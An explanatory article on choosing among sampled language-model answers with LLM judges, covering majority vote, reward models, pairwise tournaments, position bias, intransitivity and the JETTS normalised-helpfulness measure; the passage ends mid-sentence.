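# Choosing among sampled answers with an LLM judge: pairwise comparison and how much it helps

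## Sampling several answers and letting a model choose one

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model (the generator) answers one prompt N times, a selector picks one of these N candidates, and the user sees only that one. The selector can be a second language model, called an LLM judge, which compares the candidates or scores each one. Researchers also call the procedure reranking, because ranking the candidates by quality and returning the top one gives the same result.

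### Why one prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it produces the same text on every run, called the greedy answer, apart from differences caused by small numerical effects in the hardware. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. One different word early in a solution can change the reasoning that follows, so ten sampled answers may contain ten different arguments.

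Two settings control how random the draw is. The first, temperature, divides the model's raw score u for each token by a number t before the scores become probabilities:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/t) / Σ exp(u(j)/t)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at t = 1. At t = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As t approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced the other setting, top-p, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales what remains. With p = 0.9 and t = 1, the third token is dropped and the other two rise to 0.67 and 0.33.

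Top-p sampling removes the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up often enough to derail a text. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Unrestricted sampling soon produced gibberish. Beam search, which searches for highly probable text, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling after removing the unlikely tokens largely avoided both problems.

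For the short, well-defined tasks common in benchmarks, the greedy answer is a strong competitor. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, found that it beat a sampled answer on most of the tasks they tried. It also needs only one generation and no judge, so a selection method that cannot beat it is hard to justify. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, built their test of LLM judges around this comparison. Each prompt has ten candidates, the greedy answer and nine samples drawn at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.95.

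Some newer commercial models no longer let users request a greedy answer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets temperature or top-p on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a table that a user posted on OpenAI's developer forum, shows similar limits for OpenAI's reasoning models, though it is a weaker source. For such models, the practical baseline is one answer sampled at the default settings.

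### Ten answers, three of them correct

Take an invented example. Someone asks a weak model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The correct answer is 40, and the ten candidates come out like this:

| Final answer | Candidates | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | Nothing |
| 30 | 4 | Subtracted the multiples of 2 and of 5, and forgot that ten numbers are both |
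| 60 | 2 | Counted the numbers that are divisible |
| 50 | 1 | Ignored the multiples of 5 |

Suppose the greedy answer is one of the four 30s. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0.

Picking a candidate at random scores 0.3 on average. The greedy answer scores 0 because it is not 40. On a single prompt, the greedy answer can only score 0 or 1, so it gets a percentage only over a whole benchmark. The oracle, a hypothetical selector that always returns the best candidate, scores 1 and would fail only if all ten candidates were wrong.

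If the samples are independent, the best of ten is usually much better than the average one. When each sample is correct with probability s, at least one of n is correct with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, which is 97% for s = 0.3 and n = 10. The best sample also stands out when answers vary in quality rather than being right or wrong. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

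The 97% figure is too optimistic for a benchmark, however. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula gives only an upper bound when s is an average over prompts of unequal difficulty. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time on half of the prompts and never on the other half. The average is still 30%, but ten samples include a correct answer on only about half of the prompts, because extra samples don't help on the rest.

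Even so, the measured gaps are large. Bay and Yearick analysed a public log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, answered 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each. A single sample was correct about 27% of the time, but the 256 samples included a correct answer for 88% of the problems. This second figure, called coverage or pass@n, is the oracle's score. Sampling can also produce correct answers to prompts on which greedy decoding fails. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), the greedy answer was wrong on 186 problems, and pools of 16 samples contained a correct answer for 79.03% of them.

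The differences are smaller with ten candidates and a somewhat larger model. Zhou and colleagues report that on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 56.70% with a random choice among its ten candidates, 63.35% with the greedy answer and 79.88% with the oracle. A selector can therefore improve on greedy decoding by at most 16.5 points. A judge that scored 60% would do better than random choice but worse than greedy decoding, which needs no judge. To compare judges across tasks, Zhou and colleagues divide the judge's gain over the greedy answer by the oracle's gain and call this ratio normalised helpfulness.

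On HumanEval+, the greedy answer scored higher than a randomly chosen candidate for five of the six generators tested, but slightly lower for Qwen-2.5-32B (81.10% against 82.56%).

### Who picks the winner

The oracle is useful only for comparison because it needs the correct answer in advance. A working system must choose without it, and four kinds of selector are common.

Majority vote, or self-consistency, returns the most common final answer among the candidates, even if fewer than half of them gave it. It needs no second model. In the example above it returns 30, which is wrong. If the seven wrong candidates had given seven different numbers, it would have returned the correct answer, 40, with only three votes. Much of the method's success seems to come from wrong answers differing from one another. In the log of 500 mathematics problems, majority vote was right on 45%, while the correct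 answer had an outright majority of the samples on only 20%.

Majority vote fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, and more samples then only confirm the error. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found that the accuracy of majority vote leveled off while coverage kept rising past 95%. Further sampling still produced rare correct solutions, but too few to change which answer was most common.

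The vote also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, multiple-choice letters or names. Two correct pieces of code rarely match character for character, and two good letters of complaint never do. Even some mathematics sets don't allow a vote. Zhou and colleagues computed none for CHAMP, one of their three mathematics sets, because a model grades the full worded response and no step extracts a final answer. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, cite a version of self-consistency for free-form text, but such a version needs a language model to work out which answers agree, which is already a kind of judging.

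For code, a more direct method is to run the candidates against tests and keep one that passes. Formal mathematical proofs allow something similar, since a proof checker accepts or rejects each one. Testing is hard to beat where good tests exist, but somebody has to write them, and a wrong program can pass tests that cover too little. When the user supplies none, a model can try to write some. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) names two systems for software engineering, R2E-Gym and CodeMonkeys, that choose among attempts with generated tests or with verifiers that never execute the code. A generated test can itself be wrong, and may then reject a correct program.

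A reward model reads the prompt and one candidate answer and outputs a number, with no text. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people, or another model, have marked the better one. To choose an answer, the system scores all N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) writes this as the arg max of s(Y) over the samples Y. How well this works depends on how closely the score tracks quality. According to Bay and Yearick, a perfect scorer would reach coverage, a scorer that merely favours frequent answers would do no better than the vote, and real reward models fall in between.

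An LLM judge can rate each candidate, say from 1 to 5, or compare two candidates and name the better one. Zhou and colleagues gave one family of judges, SFR-Judge, a comparison prompt containing the user's instruction and two responses. The prompt tells the judge to consider first whether a response follows the instruction precisely, then its helpfulness, accuracy and detail, and to ignore the length and order of the responses. The judge writes out its reasoning and ends with A or B. A series of such verdicts must then be combined to pick one winner, for instance through a tournament. An LLM judge is slower than a reward model, but a user can change its criteria by editing the prompt, and an ordinary chat model can do the job with suitable instructions and no special training.

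A request such as "help me word an apology to my neighbour" has no final answer to count and no test to run, so only the reward model and the LLM judge can be used to choose among the samples. On problems with a checkable answer, other selection methods are available, some of which need almost no extra computation, and the judge has to outperform them as well as the greedy answer.

Experiments that compare selectors usually fix the candidates and change only the method of choosing, so any difference in the final score comes from the selection. Guan and Du, for example, sample eight solutions per problem from each of three generators, then compare majority vote, a reward model and several arrangements of LLM judges as ways to choose from the eight.

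### What the benchmarks measure

Six benchmarks matter most for judging a selector on code and instructions. Zhou and colleagues use all but LiveCodeBench, and the prompt counts are theirs.

| Benchmark | What the generator has to write | Prompts | What grades the returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | A short Python function that fits a description | 164 | Hidden tests, far more of them than in the original HumanEval |
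| MBPP+ | A beginner's-level Python function | 378 | Hidden tests, again an extended set |
| BigCodeBench | A more practical Python program that has to call functions from software libraries | 1,140 | Hidden tests |
| LiveCodeBench | A solution to a problem from a programming contest | Grows with new releases | Hidden tests |
| IFEval | A text that obeys checkable instructions, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas | 541 | A program that checks each instruction |
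| AlpacaEval | A reply to an open-ended request | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model |

On the coding benchmarks, the score is the share of problems for which the one returned program passes every test. LiveCodeBench records the release date of each contest problem, so researchers can exclude problems a model may have seen in training. In the form of IFEval used here, a text fails if it breaks any of its instructions, and the quality of the text is not measured.

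AlpacaEval instead uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare the returned reply with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote and choose the better one. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the returned reply wins. Because language models tend to favour longer answers, AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled win rate, which uses a statistical model to correct for length.

These experiments all involve two separate evaluations. The judge chooses a candidate, and the benchmark's grader marks that choice. The judge never sees the grader's marks. Zhou and colleagues kept the two evaluations apart by grading the candidates in advance and looking up the stored results only after a judge had chosen. A judge with access to those results would be the oracle, but an actual judge has to decide from reading alone whether a program will pass tests that it can neither see nor run.

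On AlpacaEval, the judge is not fully independent of the grader, GPT-4 Turbo. The judge does not see the grader's verdict, but both are language models and may well favor the same kinds of replies. The judge could therefore raise the win rate by picking replies that GPT-4 Turbo scores highly but a person would not like. Shared preferences do not raise scores on IFEval or the coding benchmarks, where a program does the grading.

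## How pairwise verdicts are turned into one winner

### One comparison, run twice

Each comparison starts with a prompt that shows the judge two candidates, A and B, with instructions that vary by task. In a version for mathematics, Zhou and colleagues told the judge to look first for a correct solution with sound reasoning, and to compare the quality of the reasoning only when both responses are correct. A version for code put correct behaviour first, then brevity and readability. Both versions describe the responses as the work of two different chatbots, although in reranking one model wrote them all.

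These prompts require the judge to name A or B, with no ties. Guan and Du let their judges answer "no preference", because two candidates may be equally right or equally wrong, and a forced choice would then add noise. Such pairs are common. If three of ten candidates are correct, 24 of the 45 possible pairs contain either two correct candidates or two wrong ones. Under a no-ties rule, one candidate in each of those pairs still gets a point.

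The system then runs the comparison again with the answers swapped, because judges are prone to position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer for its place in the prompt. A judge that outputs "A" both times has chosen two different candidates. Zhou and colleagues give a candidate one point if it wins both runs, and give each candidate half a point if the runs disagree. Guan and Du settle disagreements with a coin toss instead. The two rules give the same score on average, but the coin toss adds random variation. A knockout tournament needs a tie-breaker like the coin toss, because only one candidate can go through to the next round.

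### How often the order decides the verdict

The order in which a judge sees two answers matters most when the answers are similar, as they tend to be in reranking, where one model writes all the candidates. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of order on 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different strength wrote the answers in the easy version, and Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six in the hard version. The table gives the share of pairs on which the verdict failed to reverse when the answers were swapped, for four of the thirteen judges and for people.

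| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Position bias explains only part of this. The judges ran at their default temperature, so some verdicts would have changed even if the comparison had been repeated in the same order, and a change from a win to a tie also counts as a failure. The human figures come from a sample of 50 questions and include ordinary disagreement between people, because different students saw the two orders. Still, every judge did much worse when one model had written all the answers.

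Tests from late 2026 found similar rates. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges kept their verdict in an average of 64.8% of comparisons when the two answers were swapped. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses that contain advertising, found a mean error of 31.40% after a swap across eight judges, and 24.36% for the best judge.

The direction of the bias is harder to determine than its size. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where the judges compared summaries, GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the answer shown second, Claude-Haiku-4.5 favoured it far more strongly, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was close to neutral. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. Guan and Du found that the direction reversed within a single benchmark of Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament problems. Their GPT-5-mini judges chose the first solution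 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written the candidates, and 68% when the much weaker Qwen3-8B had. A fixed correction for each judge would therefore not work, and the safe course is to run every comparison in both orders.

Judging each pair in both orders stops a candidate from gaining by its position, but it can't show which answer the judge would have preferred without the bias. If the two verdicts disagree for 44% of the 45 pairs among ten candidates, about 20 pairs contribute nothing to the ranking.

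Feng and colleagues reduced the inconsistency by having the judge write a list of criteria once per question and apply it to every pair. This lowered the rate of failed reversals by 16.1% in relative terms. Some of the inconsistency seems to arise because a judge without such a list changes its standard from one pair to the next.

### Points, knockouts and fitted strengths

The most thorough method is a round-robin, in which the judge compares every pair of candidates and the candidate with the most points wins. With N candidates, this takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons. Copeland's rule scores each candidate by its wins minus its losses, which gives the same ranking as awarding one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The soft form of Borda counting, which suits LLM judges, adds up the judge's probabilities instead. If the judge gives A a 0.9 probability of being better than B, A receives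 0.9 points and B receives 0.1, so a clear win counts for more than a narrow one.

A Bradley–Terry model treats the verdicts as noisy evidence about a hidden strength θ for each candidate. The probability that candidate i beats candidate j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(i) − θ(j))))

The Bradley-Terry model gives each candidate a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to predict which candidate will win. Candidates of equal strength each have a 50% chance, and a candidate with a lead of 1 has a 73% chance. A program finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable and returns the strongest candidate. When every pair has met equally often, this ranking is the same as ranking by points. The model is therefore useful mainly when some pairs are missing, because it gives more credit for beating a strong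 opponent than a weak one. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, use a similar formula but update after each result, so the outcome depends on the order of the results.

In a knockout, the system pairs the candidates at random and drops the loser of each match until one remains. Every match removes one candidate, so N candidates need N−1 matches. If N is not a power of two, as with ten candidates, some candidates skip a round. Double elimination drops a candidate only after its second loss. Swiss pairing keeps every candidate and matches those with similar records in each round. After about log₂ N rounds, the candidate with the best record wins. V1, a method in which a model compares its own solutions, uses a Swiss stage after some initial comparisons.

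The formats differ most in cost. For ten candidates and both orders, the number of judge calls is:

| Method | Pairs for N candidates | Pairs for N = 10 | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | None | None | 10 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 9 | 18 |
| Double elimination | 2N − 2 or 2N − 1 | 18 or 19 | 36 or 38 |
| Swiss pairing | (N/2) × log₂ N, rounding the logarithm up | 20 | 40 |
| Round-robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 45 | 90 |

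Each comparison call is also longer because its prompt contains two candidates. With ten candidates, the judge processes 180 candidate texts in a round-robin, 36 in a knockout and 10 in single rating. A round-robin can run all its calls at once, while a knockout must run its four rounds in sequence. Single rating takes the least compute but leaves many ties because it has only five possible scores for ten candidates.

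Round-robin, which needs more comparisons than the other formats, chose correctly most often in a test by Guan and Du. They used 300 chess problems in which GPT-5.2 had to supply a legal destination for a piece. Each problem had eight candidates, and a vote among five judge prompts decided each match. A single answer was right 57.33% of the time. The knockout reached 70%, Swiss pairing 70.33%, double elimination 72.33% and round-robin 75.67%, against an oracle score of 80%. Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the available signal. It recovered 56% of the gap between a single answer and the oracle, while round-robin recovered 81%, a difference of 17 problems out of 300. On a second chess task, which asked for the best move, no knockout or Swiss format was consistently ahead.

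*Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. When weak models had written the solutions, accuracy averaged 55.2% for Bradley–Terry, 54.0% for Copeland, 45.8% for the knockout and 41.4% for Elo. When the rules chose from half of all the available solutions, including those by strong models, the knockout was the most accurate at 96.0%, followed by Bradley–Terry at 90.0%, Copeland at 88.3% and Elo at 74.3%.

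The reversal probably occurred because the three ranking rules treated each distinct final answer as one competitor, however many solutions supported it, whereas a knockout among solutions gives a common answer many entries. Having many entries helps when the common answer is usually right and hurts when it is not. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the tournament format, and Copeland's weak result on the full pool is not evidence against round-robin among individual solutions.

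### Four candidates and a cycle

The formats differ most clearly when the verdicts contradict each other. Suppose that among four candidates, A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Each verdict stays the same when the two answers swap positions, so position bias does not cause the contradiction.

In a round-robin, A, B and C each have two wins and D has none. Copeland's rule ties A, B and C, and a Bradley–Terry model gives them equal strengths. Some other rule, usually a random draw, has to break the tie.

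A knockout always produces a winner, but which one depends on the draw:

| First round | Winners | Final | Returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and C–D | A and C | C beats A | C |
| A–C and B–D | C and B | B beats C | B |
| A–D and B–C | A and B | A beats B | A |

Whichever of A, B and C meets D in the first round wins the knockout. Swiss pairing gives the same result, since the two first-round winners meet in the second round. If A is the only correct answer, the knockout and the round-robin with a random tie-break both return it one time in three, and the knockout needs only three comparisons instead of six. But the round-robin shows the tie, so the system can make more judge calls on A, B and C or use other evidence.

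Degrees of preference can also break the tie. Suppose the judge gives A a 0.9 probability of being better than B, B a 0.6 probability of being better than C, and C a 0.6 probability of being better than A. If we leave out D, A gets 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 points, C gets 1.0 and B gets 0.7. Borda counting then picks A, because it beat B clearly and lost to C only narrowly.

Yao and colleagues report a case in which an unlucky draw eliminated the correct answer to a competition problem, 254, from a knockout. It scored 0.4 against the wrong answer 128 in the second round, and the knockout eventually chose 2. Their own method, which combines all the pairwise preferences with a separate score for each solution, chose 254.

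The draw's effect on a benchmark score depends on how many correct candidates each problem has. Guan and Du repeated their knockouts with five random draws per problem. On the Harvard-MIT problems, GPT-5.2's score ranged from 36.56% to 40.86%, a difference of four problems out of 93. They attribute the small range to problems with several correct candidates, where others remain if one is eliminated.

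### How often judges contradict themselves

Three candidates that beat each other in a circle form what statisticians call a circular triad, and the judge's preferences are then intransitive. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count such triads with a formula by Kendall and Smith:

number of circular triads = C(n, 3) − Σ C(s(i), 2)

Here C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three candidates from n, and s(i) is the number of wins of candidate i. The formula works because every triple without a cycle has exactly one member that beats the other two. In the example above, A, B and C each beat both other candidates in one of the four triples, which leaves 4 − 3 = 1 cycle. A judge that chose each winner at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples on average, so the measured rates should be compared with 25%, not 100%.

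Capable judges produce far fewer intransitive triples than coin flips would. Guan and Du's judges, each applying a single criterion, were intransitive on 2.5% to 10.8% of triples. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2.0% for one set of GPT-4o judgements and higher rates for the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. In pairwise ranking, letting the judge reason before its verdict made it more accurate but less transitive.

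*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts contradicted each other more often when the models being compared were closer in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts contradicted each other more often than GPT-4 Turbo's, and at about the same rate whatever the gap in quality.

Some of the worst-looking figures mostly reflect position bias. Feng and colleagues count the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change before a judge's preferences form a consistent ranking. With six answers and both orders, there are 30 verdicts per question. On answers from one model, Gemini-2.5-Pro needed 4.08 changes on average and GPT-5-Chat needed 6.70. Every pair whose two runs disagree needs at least one change, so the rates in the earlier table already imply 3.75 and 6.54 changes. That leaves only 0.33 and 0.16 changes per question for cycles among verdicts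 that stay the same when the order is swapped.

Pokharel and colleagues had three small models rank households by need for housing and emergency patients by urgency, and found that the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant as the lists grew. A Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced strengths predicts that this share falls in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of items, because most items in a long list are then far apart in strength. The constant rate is not very surprising, because the shorter lists were random subsets of the longer ones, and a random subset has on average the same share of cycles as the whole. Best-of-N selection is similar. Extra candidates come from the same model and fall among the existing ones in quality, so sampling more of them will probably not make the comparisons easier.

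A low rate of cycles is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would produce no cycles, because any set of answers can be ranked by length.

### Why a mediocre judge can be enough

A knockout can reach a high success rate even if the judge is only slightly better than chance. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, proved this for problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. In their version, the judge compares each pair K times, and the candidate that wins most of the comparisons advances.

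The theorem rests on two assumptions about the particular problem. The generator must have some chance of a correct answer, so each candidate is correct with probability at least p_gen > 0. And for any pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the judge must choose the correct one with probability at least p_comp > 0.5. The candidates and the repeated comparisons are independent draws. Then:

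P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²)

The symbol ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct, which shrinks as N grows. The rest of the bound covers the case where a correct candidate exists but loses. To win the tournament, that candidate must get through at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ rounds. In each round, the probability that most of the K comparisons go the wrong way shrinks exponentially with K. If two correct candidates meet, a correct one advances whichever wins.

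With p_gen = 0.3, p_comp = 0.7 and N = 10, the first term of the bound is 2.8%. At K = 100, the rest adds 0.1%, so the failure probability is at most about 3%, but this takes 900 comparisons. At K = 1, the bound exceeds 100% and so gives no information.

Chen and colleagues therefore prove a second result for a fixed K. Let p be the probability that a candidate at some stage of the knockout is correct, and q the probability that a correct candidate beats an incorrect one. The winner of the next match is correct if both candidates are correct, or if one is correct and the judge picks it. This happens with probability

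p² + 2p(1 − p)q = p + (2q − 1)p(1 − p)

Each round raises the probability p that a candidate is correct, provided q is above 0.5 and p lies between 0 and 1. Starting from p = 0.3 with q = 0.7 and one comparison per match, the probability rises to 38% after one round, then to 48%, 58% and, after the fourth round, 68%. Four rounds require 16 candidates. With 1,024 candidates, the probability reaches 97%. The failure probability falls slowly toward zero, as a power of N. Generating the candidates takes N calls, and comparing them takes K(N − 1).

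A judge with position bias can still meet the assumption that it picks the correct answer more often than not, provided that the order varies. For example, a judge that picks the correct answer 95% of the time when it comes first and 25% of the time when it comes second is right 60% of the time on average if both orders are equally common.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

The requirement on p_comp applies to every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer that the generator might produce, so a high average does not show that it is met. In Guan and Du's experiments, a vote among several judge prompts preferred the correct solution in 78.4% to 92.3% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one, depending on the task and the generator. These averages are far above 50%, but a judge that was always right on most pairs and always wrong on the rest could produce them too.

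If the judge favours the correct answer in a given pair only 40% of the time, repeating the comparison makes the result worse. The majority of five comparisons is right 32% of the time, and this rate falls towards zero with more comparisons.

Chen and colleagues checked their assumption on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy with a mixture of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B rose from 45% to 55% as the number of candidates grew to 64, well short of the 100% that the theorem gives for problems that meet its conditions. They then kept only the questions on which some but not all candidates were correct and the judge seemed to beat chance. Accuracy on these questions rose from 55% to 80% in new runs before levelling off. The result supports the theory, but p_comp was an estimate, weighted towards late rounds, and selecting questions this way requires knowing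 the answers.

The gains also varied by subject. On engineering questions the judge can compare two lines of reasoning and look for the mistake, but on philosophy questions it may lack the relevant knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest that its accuracy can then fall to chance or below.

Guan and Du tested repetition by replacing the single general judgement in each match with a majority vote of five from the same judge and prompt. Accuracy on their four right-or-wrong tasks rose by only 0.7 to 3.2 points. If the errors had been independent, the gain could have been far larger on problems with both correct and incorrect candidates. For example, if a single comparison is right 75% of the time, a majority of five is right 90% of the time, and a knockout among eight candidates, 30% of them correct on average, would improve from 65% to 84%. The measured gains are not strictly comparable with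 these figures because they average over all problems, including those where every candidate is correct or none is. Even so, the five judgements seem to have shared most of their errors.

Position bias is one such shared error. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 24 of 29 questions showed a significant position effect for both judges, and repeating a comparison in the same order reproduces the effect. Swapping the order of the answers deals with position bias but not with a preference for longer answers, which persists in either order. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, the gap between judges and people on overall quality widened to 9.1 points.

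One remedy is to use different models as judges instead of asking the same one repeatedly. Chen and colleagues split both the generation and the comparisons between Llama and Qwen, and the mixture beat either model alone as the number of candidates grew. If one model always misjudges a pair, the combined verdict may still be correct if the other model is accurate enough. Guan and Du use a similar idea when they vote by separate criteria.

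Chen and colleagues also analyse a league, which returns the candidate with the highest average win rate instead of eliminating candidates after a single defeat, as a knockout does. A league can still pick a correct answer when the judge is consistently wrong about certain pairs, as long as some correct answers have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one. Comparing each of 16 candidates with four or five random opponents was about as accurate as comparing it with all 15. The league's condition can hold when the knockout's fails, and vice versa, and the two formats performed similarly in the experiments.

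Neither format protects against a wrong answer that the judge prefers to almost any other. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, analysed a closely related problem, in which a system keeps sampling until an answer passes a check such as a set of unit tests. Imperfect checks let some wrong answers through, and further sampling does not make these false positives less likely.

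Suppose 30% of answers are correct and all of them pass the check, along with 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 samples, 30 then pass correctly and 7 pass by mistake, so the returned answer is right about 81% of the time, and drawing more samples doesn't raise that. On HumanEval and MBPP, Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker generators produced more false positives. When they counted the harm done by wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

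In a tournament, the same kind of error can make extra candidates harmful. Suppose 5% of a generator's samples are wrong answers that the judge always prefers to the other 95%. A pool of ten samples then has a 40% chance of containing at least one of them, and a pool of fifty has a 92% chance. Whenever the pool contains one, a wrong answer wins both a knockout and a round-robin, even if the judge repeats each comparison many times.

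## The JETTS benchmark and its measure of normalised helpfulness

JETTS (Judge Evaluation for Test-Time Scaling) tests whether a judge improves the answers that a system returns. Zhou and colleagues at Salesforce AI Research presented it at the ICML conference in 2025. Most earlier benchmarks for judges measure how often a judge picks the better answer from a fixed pair. In JETTS, a judge picks one answer out of ten, and its score depends on how good that answer is.

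### What JETTS contains

The prompts come from eight datasets. Three cover mathematics: GSM8K (1,319 school word problems), the hardest level of MATH (1,324 competition problems) and CHAMP (270 competition problems). Three cover code (HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench), and two cover instruction following (AlpacaEval and IFEval).

Eight generators wrote the answers. Four general models, Llama-3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen-2.5 32B and 72B, answered every dataset (B stands for billions of parameters). Two mathematics models, DeepSeek-Math 7B and Qwen-2.5-Math 7B, answered only the mathematics sets, and two coding models, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B, answered only the coding sets. That makes 44 combinations of dataset and generator. For every prompt in each combination, the judge chooses among one greedy answer and nine samples without being told which one is greedy.

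The ten judges are language models with between 7B and 70B parameters that their developers trained further for judging. Skywork-Critic only names a winner, while SFR-Judge also writes out its reasons. Nine of the judges compared answers in pairs in a round-robin, but Themis 8B can only rate answers one at a time. Zhou and colleagues also ran three reward models and an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a judging prompt.

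When a judge rates answers one at a time and several tie for the highest rating, Zhou and colleagues average over the tied answers. If three tie and two of them are correct, the judge earns two thirds of a point. Where a judge can both rate and compare, the leaderboard uses whichever method gave the higher average.

JETTS also has a beam-search task, in which the judge picks the most promising partial answers as the generator writes, and a refinement task, in which the generator revises its answer after receiving the judge's critique.

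Because the candidates and their grades are public, anyone can test a new reranking judge without running a generator. However, company policy prevents Zhou, Xu and colleagues from releasing the weights of the SFR-Judge models or offering access to them, according to *JETTS*, the software package's documentation. Outsiders can therefore check the candidates in the example below, but not the judge's choices.

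### The formula, and a judge that made things worse

Normalised helpfulness, h, compares the judge's gain over the greedy answer with the largest gain that was possible:

h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_oracle − p_greedy)

Each p is an average score over a whole dataset. A judge with h = 1 does as well as the oracle. When h = 0, the judge's choices score the same as the greedy answers, so the extra samples and comparisons did not improve the score. When h is negative, the judge's choices score worse on average than the greedy answers.

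Take Qwen-2.5-Coder 7B on the 164 problems of HumanEval+, with SFR-Judge 70B as the judge:

| Selection | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 81.52% | 133.7 on average |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 84.15% | 138 |
| Greedy answer | 86.59% | 142 |
| Oracle | 93.90% | 154 |

The greedy answer fails on 22 problems, and on 12 of those at least one of the nine samples is correct. These 12 problems are all that a judge could add. SFR-Judge 70B instead finished four problems below the greedy answer:

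h = (138 − 142) / (154 − 142) = −4/12 = −0.33

So the judge's choices lowered the score by a third of what a perfect selector would have added. The judge may have chosen correct answers for some of the 12 problems, but then it also replaced more than four correct greedy answers with wrong ones.

A net difference of four problems is weak evidence that SFR-Judge 70B is bad at choosing code, though the case does illustrate how h works. Even if the judge's choice and the greedy answer differed on only four problems, all in the greedy answer's favour, a split that uneven in either direction would occur one time in eight if each were equally likely to win. If they differed on more problems, the evidence would be weaker still.

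It was the best of the nine judges that compared this generator's answers in pairs, but none did as well as the greedy answer. The answers chosen by the worst judge, Prometheus-2 7B, solved 123 problems, which gives h = −1.58. The measure cannot exceed 1, but it can fall well below −1 when the greedy answer is close to the oracle.

### Greedy or random as the baseline

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, starts from random choice instead and calls the result recovery:

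recovery = (p_judge − p_random) / (p_oracle − p_random)

For the selection above, this is (84.15 − 81.52) / (93.90 − 81.52) = +0.21. The judge, its choices and the oracle are the same as before, but the sign changes because the judge's score lies between the two baselines. Of the other eight judges, four also scored between the baselines and four did worse than random choice.

Comparing a judge with random choice shows whether it can tell good answers from bad ones. A judge that rates every candidate equally leaves the choice to a random draw, so its recovery is 0 on average. Comparing a judge with the greedy baseline shows whether it is worth adding to a system that can already return a greedy answer. For Qwen-2.5-Coder, the judge had some ability to tell the answers apart, but returning the greedy answer would still have been better.

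Recovery is also the more practical measure when a provider does not offer greedy decoding, because the user's alternative is then a single sample. The JETTS figure is still slightly off for this case, because its random choice draws from a pool that includes the greedy answer. On this task, the nine samples alone average about 81.0%, while all ten candidates average 81.5%.

If h_random is the normalised helpfulness of random choice, each measure can be worked out from the other:

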